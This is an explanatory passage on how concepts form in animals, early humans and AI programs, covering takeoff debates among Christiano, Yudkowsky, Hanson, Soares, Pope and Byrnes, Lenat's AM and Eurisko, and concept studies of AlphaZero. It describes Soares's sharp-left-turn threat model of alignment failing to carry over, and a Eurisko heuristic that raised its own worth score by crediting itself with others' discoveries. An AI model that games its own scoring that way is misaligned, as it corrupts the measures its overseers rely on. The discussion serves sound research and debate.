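Numbers are a better test of concept formation, because the learner has to go beyond the examples. Children take years to learn what "one" to "four" mean, though they can already recite a longer list of number words. Then they realise that each word on the list means exactly one more than the word before, and work out what the rest mean without further teaching. According to Pepperberg's *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2020), however, the animals that learned numerals found five, six and seven no easier to learn than the earlier ones.

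The exception was Alex, a parrot. *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* describes how Alex learned the numerals 7 and 8, and their order relative to the smaller ones, without seeing any sets of seven or eight objects. He then inferred exactly how many each stood for, though a parrot's brain is far smaller than a chimpanzee's. Some people with ordinary human brains have no exact arithmetic. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* gives the Pirahã and Munduruku of the Amazon as examples, and concludes that arithmetic depends on culture as well as inborn ability. Brain size is therefore a poor guide to who will have a concept of exact number.

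Two of the replies to Penn and colleagues address whether human intelligence emerged in a jump. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt compared the difference between human and animal minds to that between ice and water, which are different in kind even though the temperature separating them changes smoothly. Thomas Suddendorf, in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributes the apparent discontinuity to the extinction of every species closely related to humans. Language models would also seem to have made a jump if all those between GPT-2 and today's were deleted. Burghardt's point leaves room for a real threshold, but Suddendorf's means that we can't tell from living apes how abrupt it was.

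### The archaeological record

Archaeologists can look for the missing stages directly, though they have to infer concepts from the objects they find. Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* describes the anthropologist Richard Klein's view that modern behaviour began in a revolution in East Africa roughly 45,000 years ago. Beads from Twilight Cave in Kenya, about 40,000 years old, may have been among the first symbols. The idea of a revolution started in Europe, where the stone tools of this period differ sharply from earlier ones. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* describes how researchers extended the idea to the whole world after a conference at Cambridge in the late 1980s.

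McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, blame the idea of a sudden revolution on a focus on Europe. The earliest modern human fossils, from Africa and the Levant, are more than 100,000 years old. McBrearty and Brooks found many of the supposedly new behaviours, including bone tools, long-distance trade and the use of pigment, in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier than the revolution was thought to have happened. These behaviours appeared at different places and times, which suggests that people developed modern behaviour gradually.

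Part of the disagreement is over what counts as evidence. In an MIT OpenCourseWare handout that states the sudden view, art older than 50,000 years counts only if there are fairly many patterned objects from sealed layers. This rule excludes accidental scratches, but it would also make a slow beginning look abrupt, because the earliest examples of anything tend to be rare.

d'Errico and Stringer (2011), in *Evolution, revolution or saltation scenario for the emergence of modern cultures?*, set out a third possibility besides a sudden or a gradual origin. Innovations may have appeared, vanished and reappeared in several populations, Neanderthals included, before they finally lasted. If so, the ability to form the relevant concepts was older and more widespread than the lasting record of them.

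On any of these accounts the change was quick by evolutionary standards, since even 200,000 years is only about 3% of the time since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated. But none of the accounts fits a simple threshold in brain size. If the revolution happened 45,000 years ago, people with modern anatomy had already existed for more than 50,000 years, so something other than anatomy must have triggered it. If the change was gradual, there may have been no single moment to explain.

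### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that human abilities grew very quickly but disputes what this implies for engineers building AI. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he argues that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology", for science or for accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for them. When selection began to favor those abilities, they improved easily and quickly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument.

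Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes better and better products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about sales from the beginning would not have seen such a jump. Christiano expects AI developers to resemble the second company because they are trying to make useful systems. They should therefore find the easy improvements early, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

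Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection never prepared any animal for those fields. It shaped the brains of human ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and those brains turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants as well. He conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for generality. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight.

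A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes that make apes better at accumulating culture almost certainly existed, since evolution found some. This narrows the disagreement about AI to whether engineers would overlook similar changes for long.

Christiano's answer seems right for usefulness in general, because a company that misses an easy improvement loses customers to one that finds it. It is weaker for concept formation, because developers can only select for what they can measure, and this ability still has no agreed measure. If they train systems to predict text and pass tests, concept formation may improve only as a by-product, much as the capacity for science did in human ancestors. Christiano's argument would then give reason to expect smooth growth in test scores, but little reason to expect the same of new concepts. Developers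 could select for concept formation by rewarding new concepts directly, to the extent that anyone learns to recognise them.

### Brains or culture

Hanson's example of a group of improved people in the forest, who would lose to everyone else because they lack a culture, suggests another explanation of the human jump. Perhaps it came from people's ability to keep the concepts that earlier people formed, and individuals are not that much better than apes at forming them.

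A simple model shows how this could cause a jump. Suppose each generation of a species thinks of one new useful idea and passes on a fixed share, *r*, of all the ideas it has. The stock of ideas then settles at 1/(1 − *r*). A species that passes on half its ideas will have 2, one that passes on 90% will have 10, and one that passes on 99% will have 100. If nothing is lost, the stock grows without limit. The individuals are equally inventive in every case. The model leaves out a great deal, including how old ideas help in finding new ones, which would make the effect stronger.

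Apes pass on some skills and have even been seen training the next generation to use tools, but they may learn less from one another than children do. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and five-year-olds chose the box that seemed to hold the larger reward. When a second view through a distorting lens contradicted the first, both groups looked again before deciding. When a partner pointed to the other box, the children looked again but the chimpanzees ignored the partner. An ape that ignores disagreement will miss corrections from other apes.

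The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy attributed much of human intelligence to culture. They thought a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues disagree. They note that decades of teaching language-like symbols to animals have not given them human powers of reasoning, and that deaf children without a sign language sometimes invent one with its own grammar. They also cite a man who had lost the ability to produce or understand sentences but still managed the family finances and passed tests of causal reasoning.

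The evidence fits a mixture of innate ability and accumulated culture. People seem to be born with an ability to handle abstract relations that apes lack or have much less of, and a culture of science could not have started without it. But that ability existed for tens of thousands of years before anyone formed the concept of a negative number. Individuals' ability to form concepts may have risen gradually while humanity's stock of concepts grew much faster. Today's language models start with much of that stock, so AI developers have already gained most of what human culture can add and can't gain it again. However, AIs that accumulated their own concepts might begin another such rise.

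### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) draws a more alarming lesson from human evolution. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, and it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Once people understood enough to invent contraception, many used it. Soares expects a similar change in AI, called the sharp left turn. In this prediction, some team's AI will at some point begin to work well far outside the situations it trained on, and will master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its greatest feats. Soares expects that its alignment, meaning the match between its aims and its makers' intentions, will not carry over in the same way.

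Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), answers that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution acts on genes, and most of what an animal learns dies with it. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Evolution had been producing fast learners for hundreds of millions of years, so a sudden acceleration was to be expected once human ancestors could pass on some of what they learned.

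AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. To repeat evolution's situation, they would have to train enormous numbers of models from scratch, delete each one, and keep only slight adjustments to the design. Pope concludes that AI has no hidden billionfold reserve to release. A fast takeoff could still happen, for example if AIs sped up AI research or improved their own training data, but Pope thinks evolution gives no reason to expect one.

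*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes's review of the dispute, accepts much of this but finds a gap. Byrnes argues that progress needs new ideas that people can pass on, a way of selecting the good ones, and the ability to keep building on them. He thinks Pope deals only with how ideas are produced and transmitted. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes calls this ability discernment, and it improves with practice. In chess the rules settle who has won, and in formal mathematics software can check a proof, but economics and philosophy have nothing comparable. In early 2025 Byrnes judged that no publicly available AI had all three ingredients to any significant degree.

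Discernment is close to what concept formation requires. To keep a new concept, a thinker has to recognise that it is better than the old ones, often before any outside test can confirm it. Discernment also weakens one of the limits Pope sees on fast progress, that an AI will need new experimental data before it can get far in a new field. Byrnes replies that some scientists make much more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that much published data has never been properly analysed. A system with better concepts might therefore need fewer experiments than its makers expected.

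Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and prefers to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. Genes then correspond to the program that developers write. Byrnes imagines a designer who made human beings 100,000 years ago and came back today to find ice cream, video games and contraceptive pills. The designer would be astonished, even though the design had hardly changed and people had just kept forming ideas and building on them.

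That part of the human case survives Pope's criticism because it depends on what minds do after they exist, not on how evolution made them. It is also a problem for the gradualist claim, because a company that compares each new model with the last could miss a change that comes from letting one model work for a long time and keep what it learns. However, human developers could watch their systems far more closely than the imaginary designer did. Byrnes expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but doubts that people will use the time well.

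## AM and Eurisko, programs that invented concepts

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to write down how mathematicians judge which new ideas are worth pursuing. He put the result into a program called AM, which started from simple facts about sets and arrived at prime numbers. AM proposed concepts and conjectures, which is part of what mathematicians now call theory building, but it couldn't prove anything. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules, and in 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

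### How AM chose what to do

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with labelled slots. The frame for prime numbers, shortened from an example in Lenat's 1976 thesis, *AM*, looked roughly like this:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| Definition | The number of divisors is 2 |
| Examples | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| Near misses | 0, 1 |
| Generalisations | Numbers; numbers with an even number of divisors |
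| Specialisations | Odd primes; prime pairs |
| Conjectures | Unique factorisation; Goldbach's conjecture |
| Worth | 800 |

Lenat gave AM 115 frames for elementary notions such as equality and set union. The frames had 25 kinds of slot, and most of the slots were blank. All AM did was choose a slot and try to fill it. Sometimes this produced a new concept, and if the concept scored well enough, it got its own frame with more blank slots to fill.

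About 250 rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics, guided this work. Some filled a concept's slots, for example by testing each number AM already had to find examples of primes. Others created concepts, such as the overlap of two existing ones. Heuristics could also suggest tasks. If AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic suggested generalising it, because a slightly looser concept might be more interesting.

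AM kept proposed tasks, with the reasons for each, on a list called the agenda. It calculated each task's priority from those reasons, so a task that several rules had proposed for different reasons could rise up the list. Tasks similar to the last one got a bonus, which tended to keep the program on one subject. AM took the top task, gave it time and memory according to how good its reasons were, and went on to the next. It was not working toward a particular theorem, and a run took a couple of hours of processor time.

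### From sets to prime numbers

AM searched for examples of equal sets, found hardly any, and therefore generalised its test for equality. The looser test passed any two collections of the same length, such as {a, b} and {x, y}. AM used this test to define the natural numbers at its 44th task.

Multiplication followed at task 57. AM's first version used bags, which are collections that may contain the same item more than once. To multiply 2 by 3, this version replaces each item in a bag of two with a bag of three, then empties everything into a single bag of six. AM later reached multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition. When the four definitions turned out to agree, it gave multiplication a high worth score.

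One heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting function. For multiplication, the inverse lists the ways of splitting a number into factors, so 18 gives 18, 2 × 9, 3 × 6 and 2 × 3 × 3. This led to the concept of a number's divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and at task 66 AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, and only the number 1 with exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and made each of these groups a new concept.

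AM found that all its examples of numbers with three divisors were perfect squares. It did this by picking one example, 49, listing the other concepts that 49 belonged to, and checking whether the remaining ten examples belonged to them too. At task 67 it took the square roots and found that each root had exactly two divisors. This is a theorem, since only the square of a prime has exactly three divisors, but AM had only examples as evidence. It estimated the chance of a coincidence at less than one in 1,000 and raised the score of the two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call them "primes".

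At task 80, AM conjectured the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, that every number above 1 has exactly one prime factorization. It examined addition in the same way and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), Lenat reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. It found no mathematics new to humanity on its own, though its concept of numbers with unusually many divisors inspired some new mathematics. Lenat admitted that most of its less celebrated concepts were already known or worthless. One concept checked whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a third.

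### Why AM stalled

AM never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation, and its progress in number theory stopped. It isolated the numbers that have no whole square root but never came close to fractions. In his thesis, Lenat explained that AM could create new concepts but had difficulty creating heuristics for them. A rule that works well on sets may be little help with primes, and people usually learn which rules work in a subject by looking back on their earlier work in it.

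By 1983 Lenat had a less flattering explanation. He wrote in *EURISKO* that AM had really been exploring short programs in the language Lisp rather than mathematical concepts. A piece of Lisp code defined each concept by testing whether something was an example of it. For "set of sets", the code checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" in this code, assume that the result defined a similar concept, and look for examples. In this case the result was "list of lists", which is a sensible concept.

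Such edits often worked because Lisp can express elementary mathematics briefly. A language with 20 symbols has only 8,000 strings of three symbols, but about 10 trillion strings of ten. A program that makes fairly blind changes will therefore often find useful concepts that take three symbols to write, but hardly ever ones that take ten. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer of its edits produced anything useful.

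In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that the choice of representation is crucial to forming theories, and asked where the meaning of the discovered concepts resided. Some of it must have been in what Lenat supplied. He conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because the program already had the concept of a bag, the natural way to represent numbers to be added or multiplied.

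An experiment in the thesis fits this explanation. Lenat made AM alternate between its top-rated task and a task chosen at random, which slowed it by only a factor of two. If useful concepts were close together, choosing carefully among tasks would have made little difference. But the random tasks also came from the agenda, so some heuristic had already marked each of them as plausible. The experiment is therefore better evidence about AM's ranking of tasks than about its heuristics as a whole.

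All this was hard to see from the thesis. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, criticized AI researchers for building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, and used the program as an example. The thesis presented AM as a large set of separate rules under a simple agenda, and Ritchie and Hanna questioned whether the code was that tidy.

Lenat had already drafted a reply in 1982. He strongly agreed with their moral but wished they had chosen somebody else's program. He admitted some sloppiness and confirmed several of their guesses about the code. For example, the thesis listed 242 heuristics, but the program had combined them into about 150 pieces, some very big. He insisted that the agenda worked as he had described and that only some of the rules were complicated. He also said that the passages they found obscure, about writing and testing tiny Lisp programs,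 concerned a fundamental source of AM's power. That last point supports their criticism, because a reader of the thesis could easily have given the mathematical heuristics most of the credit.

In 1987, Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Cyrano, an MIT reimplementation of Eurisko, also started with operations on sets and arrived at the concept of number.

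### A program that rewrote its own rules

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to supply the new heuristics that AM lacked. It stored each heuristic as a frame, like any other concept, so heuristics could work on one another. At first the results were terrible, because the "if" and "then" parts of a heuristic could each be more than a page long, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it. Over six years Lenat divided these parts among dozens of more specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes began to produce useful rules again.

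In one case, a heuristic had often succeeded, so another heuristic led Eurisko to generalise it by replacing an "and" in its conditions with "or". The new version seemed relevant much more often than the original but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and created a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

Other changes were less helpful. Lenat found that one new heuristic had reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. He had to protect a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the system. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code controlling its main loop, but its attempts always caused bugs.

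In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, or about one every 45 hours, and none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. In a self-improvement loop, these 11 heuristics would have made the next ones easier to find, but the totals don't show whether they did.

### The Traveller tournaments

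Eurisko's best-known success was in the Traveller fleet tournament, a wargame competition in which each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 hand-written frames and gave it a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The program varied the design, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

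The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy had 15 of its 20 ships left after the first exchange of fire, and Eurisko had 81. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship and Eurisko had 46. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and a very different fleet from Eurisko won again in 1982.

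Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He said that all the innovative designs came from Eurisko but that neither of them could have won alone. Lenat contributed mostly what Byrnes calls discernment. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on the problem, and after every 12 hours or so he went through the results, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked.

Most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. But one of Eurisko's own rules was more general and recommended choosing a nearly extreme value for almost everything, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100. That rule remained useful in 1982, after many of the specific designs had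 become illegal or useless.

That rule is a modest candidate for a superhuman concept, since it helped Eurisko beat experienced players who had jeered at its fleets. But a similar, less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so at least one rival had found part of the same answer. Lenat also thought that Eurisko did well because people had explored so little of the game. He advised using such programs in new fields rather than well-studied ones, where people had already found most of what was easy to find. A program could therefore look superhuman in one field and subhuman in another without any change in its ability to form concepts.

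Outsiders could not check the results for a long time. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) said that, as far as its author knew, nobody had ever confirmed them. Lenat later said he had kept no copy of either program, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, which reports that the source code for both was found in public archives. Eurisko's code became available only after Lenat's death in 2023, according to LessWrong's entry on the program.

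### Two readings of Eurisko

Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from Eurisko. Yudkowsky accepted that it could modify its heuristics, including those that modified other heuristics, but thought it lacked insight into the space it was searching. On this reading, Eurisko's self-improvement was too weak to sustain itself, and its failure is no reason to expect a program with stronger self-improvement to fail.

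Readers of *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* disagreed about whether the next attempt would be dangerous. One saw Eurisko as a first step in haphazard self-modification that would end in disaster if anyone took it far enough. Another thought nobody familiar with the AI of the time could be alarmed, and cited a recent paper by leading researchers in which a simulated monkey learned to use a light switch and a bell in a tiny playroom. A third replied that weak results offer little reassurance if ability can jump, as it seems to have between apes and humans.

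Hanson thought that anyone impressed by Eurisko should take seriously the lesson that led its creator, Lenat, to build Cyc, which was that content matters more than architecture. If Lenat was right, a program that improves its own design will soon stall for lack of content, so a foom driven by better architecture is less likely.

But Lenat had changed his mind about the lesson. In 1983 he mostly blamed representation, and thought a good way of expressing knowledge was even more necessary than new heuristics. Ten years later, he and his colleague Guha listed representation with architecture and implementation as things that could take AI only so far without content. Hanson relied on the later opinion. The earlier one is closer to Yudkowsky's, because if the programs stalled due to how they expressed concepts, a better design might fix the problem in many subjects at once.

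Lenat's remedy partly supports each of them. If a program could invent a compact new vocabulary whenever its definitions became too long, it might keep finding useful concepts far beyond the point where AM stopped. Eurisko had begun to do this, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat needed six years to develop the vocabulary that made this possible, adding one small category at a time.

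## Chess and Go programs

Lenat had to review Eurisko's results and remove its bad rules by hand. Chess and Go programs can learn without such help because the rules of the game determine who has won. In both games, programs have gone from beginner level to far above the best human players, and researchers have since examined the concepts inside one of the strongest programs.

### Decades in chess, two years in Go

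Chess programs took about 30 years to go from club player to champion. Mac Hack entered human tournaments in 1967 and played like an ordinary club member. Belle reached master strength in 1983, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Deep Blue needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary hardware were then rated about 2400 to 2500 Elo, and Kasparov about 2800. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and one rated 400 points higher has 91%. No reigning world champion lost a match to a program on an ordinary computer until Vladimir Kramnik did in 2006.

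Progress in Go looked much more sudden. Until 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game on a full-sized board. DeepMind's AlphaGo did so that October, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. Programs went from strong amateur to champion in about two years, but they had taken decades to get from beginner to strong amateur, so crossing the whole human range took a long time in Go too. The last step did not surprise forecasters much. Just before the match with Lee, forecasts on two sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

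AlphaGo first learned from games played by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and improved by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates, for a given position, how promising each move is and who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. This is a feedback loop, but the learning procedure never changes, so it is weaker than the recursive self-improvement Yudkowsky had in mind.

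AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in three days, according to *More AI self training victories* (2017). It then beat an earlier version that had learned from human games by 100 games to none, using four of Google's AI chips against the other version's 48. Training took far more chips than playing a match. A full training run of AlphaZero, the next version, needed thousands of them for several days, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. AlphaZero could in principle learn any two-player strategy game from its rules, as *Truth From Zero?* (2017) explains, and it became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

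The three days were the length of one training run, but researchers had needed years to find a design that worked. The run still fits poorly with the gradualist claim, because a company could hardly have sold the intermediate versions. Customers would have gone straight from the older, weaker programs to one that no human could beat.

### How much computing power the climb took

Steven Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* uses AlphaZero's short last step from skilled human to strongly superhuman play as a model for a future kind of AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that this step would probably take about 30 to 300 times more computing power.

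Greenblatt assumes that there are 100,000 to a million Go players whose skill follows a bell curve, and he measures skill in standard deviations above the median. He puts a skilled human at 2, a level that about one player in 44 reaches, and the best human at about 4.5. He puts a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human. Going from skilled human to strongly superhuman therefore requires a gain of 5.5 standard deviations. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds *s* standard deviations, computing power must grow by a factor of 10^(5.5/*s*).

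| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Increase in computing power needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 24 times |
| 3 | about 68 times |
| 2 | about 560 times |
| 1.2 | about 38,000 times |

Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, guesses that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing power. His range of 30 to 300 times as much computing power covers most of what that guess implies. The guess comes from one training run, in which AlphaGo Zero's rating rose between hours 15 and 40 from about 2400, roughly that of the 1,000th best human, to about 4000, somewhat above the best human. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the computing power, or more than 4 per tenfold increase.

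Greenblatt lowers the figure because a single run can make progress look too fast. Training adjusts the network in smaller steps as the run goes on, which can raise performance late in the run. A network sized for a long run is also the wrong size for a short one. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more computing power to reach the same ratings. Greenblatt also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, crossed the human range more slowly.

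The last row of the table uses the rate he expects for AI in general once it matches top experts, which he bases largely on language models' test scores. He also thinks Go programs might gain only about 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase if they could not search during play. The estimate of 30 to 300 times is therefore rough and comes from one favourable case. Moving from Go to AI in general could change it by a factor of more than 100.

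Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't determine how long the climb would take. If a developer's computing power quadruples every year, a 30-fold increase takes about two and a half years and a 300-fold increase about four. If the developer already owns the machines and has been using them for something else, either increase could take weeks.

Better methods can also substitute for more hardware. Eric Jang said in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that by 2020 KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, had cut the computing power needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40. That saving alone is within Greenblatt's range, though it took until roughly three years after AlphaGo Zero.

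Nothing in Go seems to have kept programs near the human level once they reached it. The Redwood Research post suggests that the best Go program anyone could now build would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program could in principle get this strong by searching faster, with no better concepts than people have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Kramnik, studied AlphaZero's network without its search. They looked inside the network to see whether a program that had never seen a human game had formed human concepts.

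The researchers started with positions from human games and used ordinary code, much of it from the chess program Stockfish, to score each position for a concept such as king safety. Then they ran AlphaZero's network on the same positions and recorded the 16,384 numbers that one layer produced for each. They trained a probe to estimate king safety from a weighted sum of a few of those numbers. They tested it on 30,000 positions it had not seen, using a scale on which a perfect probe would score 1 and one that always guessed the average would score 0. They repeated this for more than 100 concepts, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points in a training run of a million steps.

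A network might contain a concept without relying on it, so they also measured how much each concept helped to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of who was winning. The two measures, together with the moves AlphaZero preferred, give the following timetable.

| Training step | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces each side has) and space begin to predict AlphaZero's judgement |
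| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it, though weakly |
| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts improve sharply, and the influence of the subtler concepts grows |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopts standard openings |
| After 128,000 | Its values for the pieces are close to those in chess books |

Material came first, as it does for human beginners, and many other concepts then became readable in the network at about the same time. AlphaZero's openings changed just as fast. Within 10,000 training steps, or 1% of the run, it went from hardly favouring the most common first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, to fully adopting it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had by then learned enough about material and mobility to recognise a good opening. If so, this is a small threshold effect, in which a few basic concepts make many other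 things learnable.

How sudden this was depends on whether one counts training steps or doublings of them. Step 32,000 is only 3% of the way through the run. But it takes about 15 doublings to get there from the first step and only five more to reach the end, so on that scale the burst came three-quarters of the way through. The longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), adds that the timing depends on training settings, such as how often a newer network takes over the self-play games.

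Playing strength did not jump at the end of this process. In quick games from openings Kramnik chose, doubling the training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps added about 350 Elo points, and the next doubling added about 140. Before seeing the probe results, Kramnik compared games between the different versions. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and that later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king, which agrees well with the timetable.

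A second network, trained from a different random starting point, developed the concepts in much the same way. This is relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that two AIs running the same code would form their own private concepts of an apple. Measured against human concepts, the two networks learned similar things. But the researchers trained new probes for each network, so we can't tell from this result whether one network could have used the other's concepts directly.

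The networks still favored different moves. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, an old and popular opening, two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Many experts now consider the replies equally good, though they long thought one was slightly worse. AlphaZero also began with no preference among first moves and narrowed its choices, whereas recorded human games began with an overwhelming preference for one first move and became more varied over five centuries. Mumford's suggestion that different cultures can reach mathematical truths in different orders seems to apply to chess as well.

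Human concepts explained the early layers of the network much better than the later ones. Probe scores typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. For threats and some measures of material, they rose and then fell in well-trained networks. The researchers also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in later layers.

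Those layers may contain concepts that people lack, but they may also just compute which move to play, or store familiar concepts in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Several concepts about pawns were hard to read anywhere in the network, possibly because a probe restricted to a few numbers works poorly for anything spread across the board. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself.

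Sometimes a probe's errors were informative. The researchers looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of the positions where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring code can ignore this because its search will find the capture anyway, but AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for the next move without search.

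### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes need labelled concepts, so *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used another method to look for unfamiliar ones. Hewitt and colleagues cite its experiment with four grandmasters as evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine.

The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably depend on something that the program learned late. For each one they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity, a list of weights *v*, that satisfied

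*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at each step, where *z* is the network's activity in the position reached. Among the possible directions they preferred the one with the smallest total weight, which keeps most of the weights at zero. The result is a candidate for whatever AlphaZero was trying to increase with its plan. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Many candidates were noise, applied to only one position, or were already familiar. The researchers filtered out useless ones by trying to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained this student on example positions and tested it on new examples of the same concept. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that the examples taught something more specific than general chess skill. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

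The next filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. They kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's set than from the grandmasters' set. That removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original ones passed both filters. A candidate that passed fits AlphaZero's play better than it fits the sampled human play, but some player may still have thought of it.

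An earlier version of the paper (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but doesn't say which score belonged to which player. Each player received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved one set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and finally solved a new set on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

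| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant but call the study a proof of concept. A cruder check gives weaker evidence of improvement. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time.

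A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of players who practised without learning these concepts. The grandmasters may have learned only that the right answer would look strange, and so searched for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but think such experienced players look for unusual ideas anyway. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two sets prevents deliberate bias, but with so few puzzles the second set could still have been easier by chance. Some of the computer students trained on random positions, which provided a suitable comparison. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have made the human result much more convincing.

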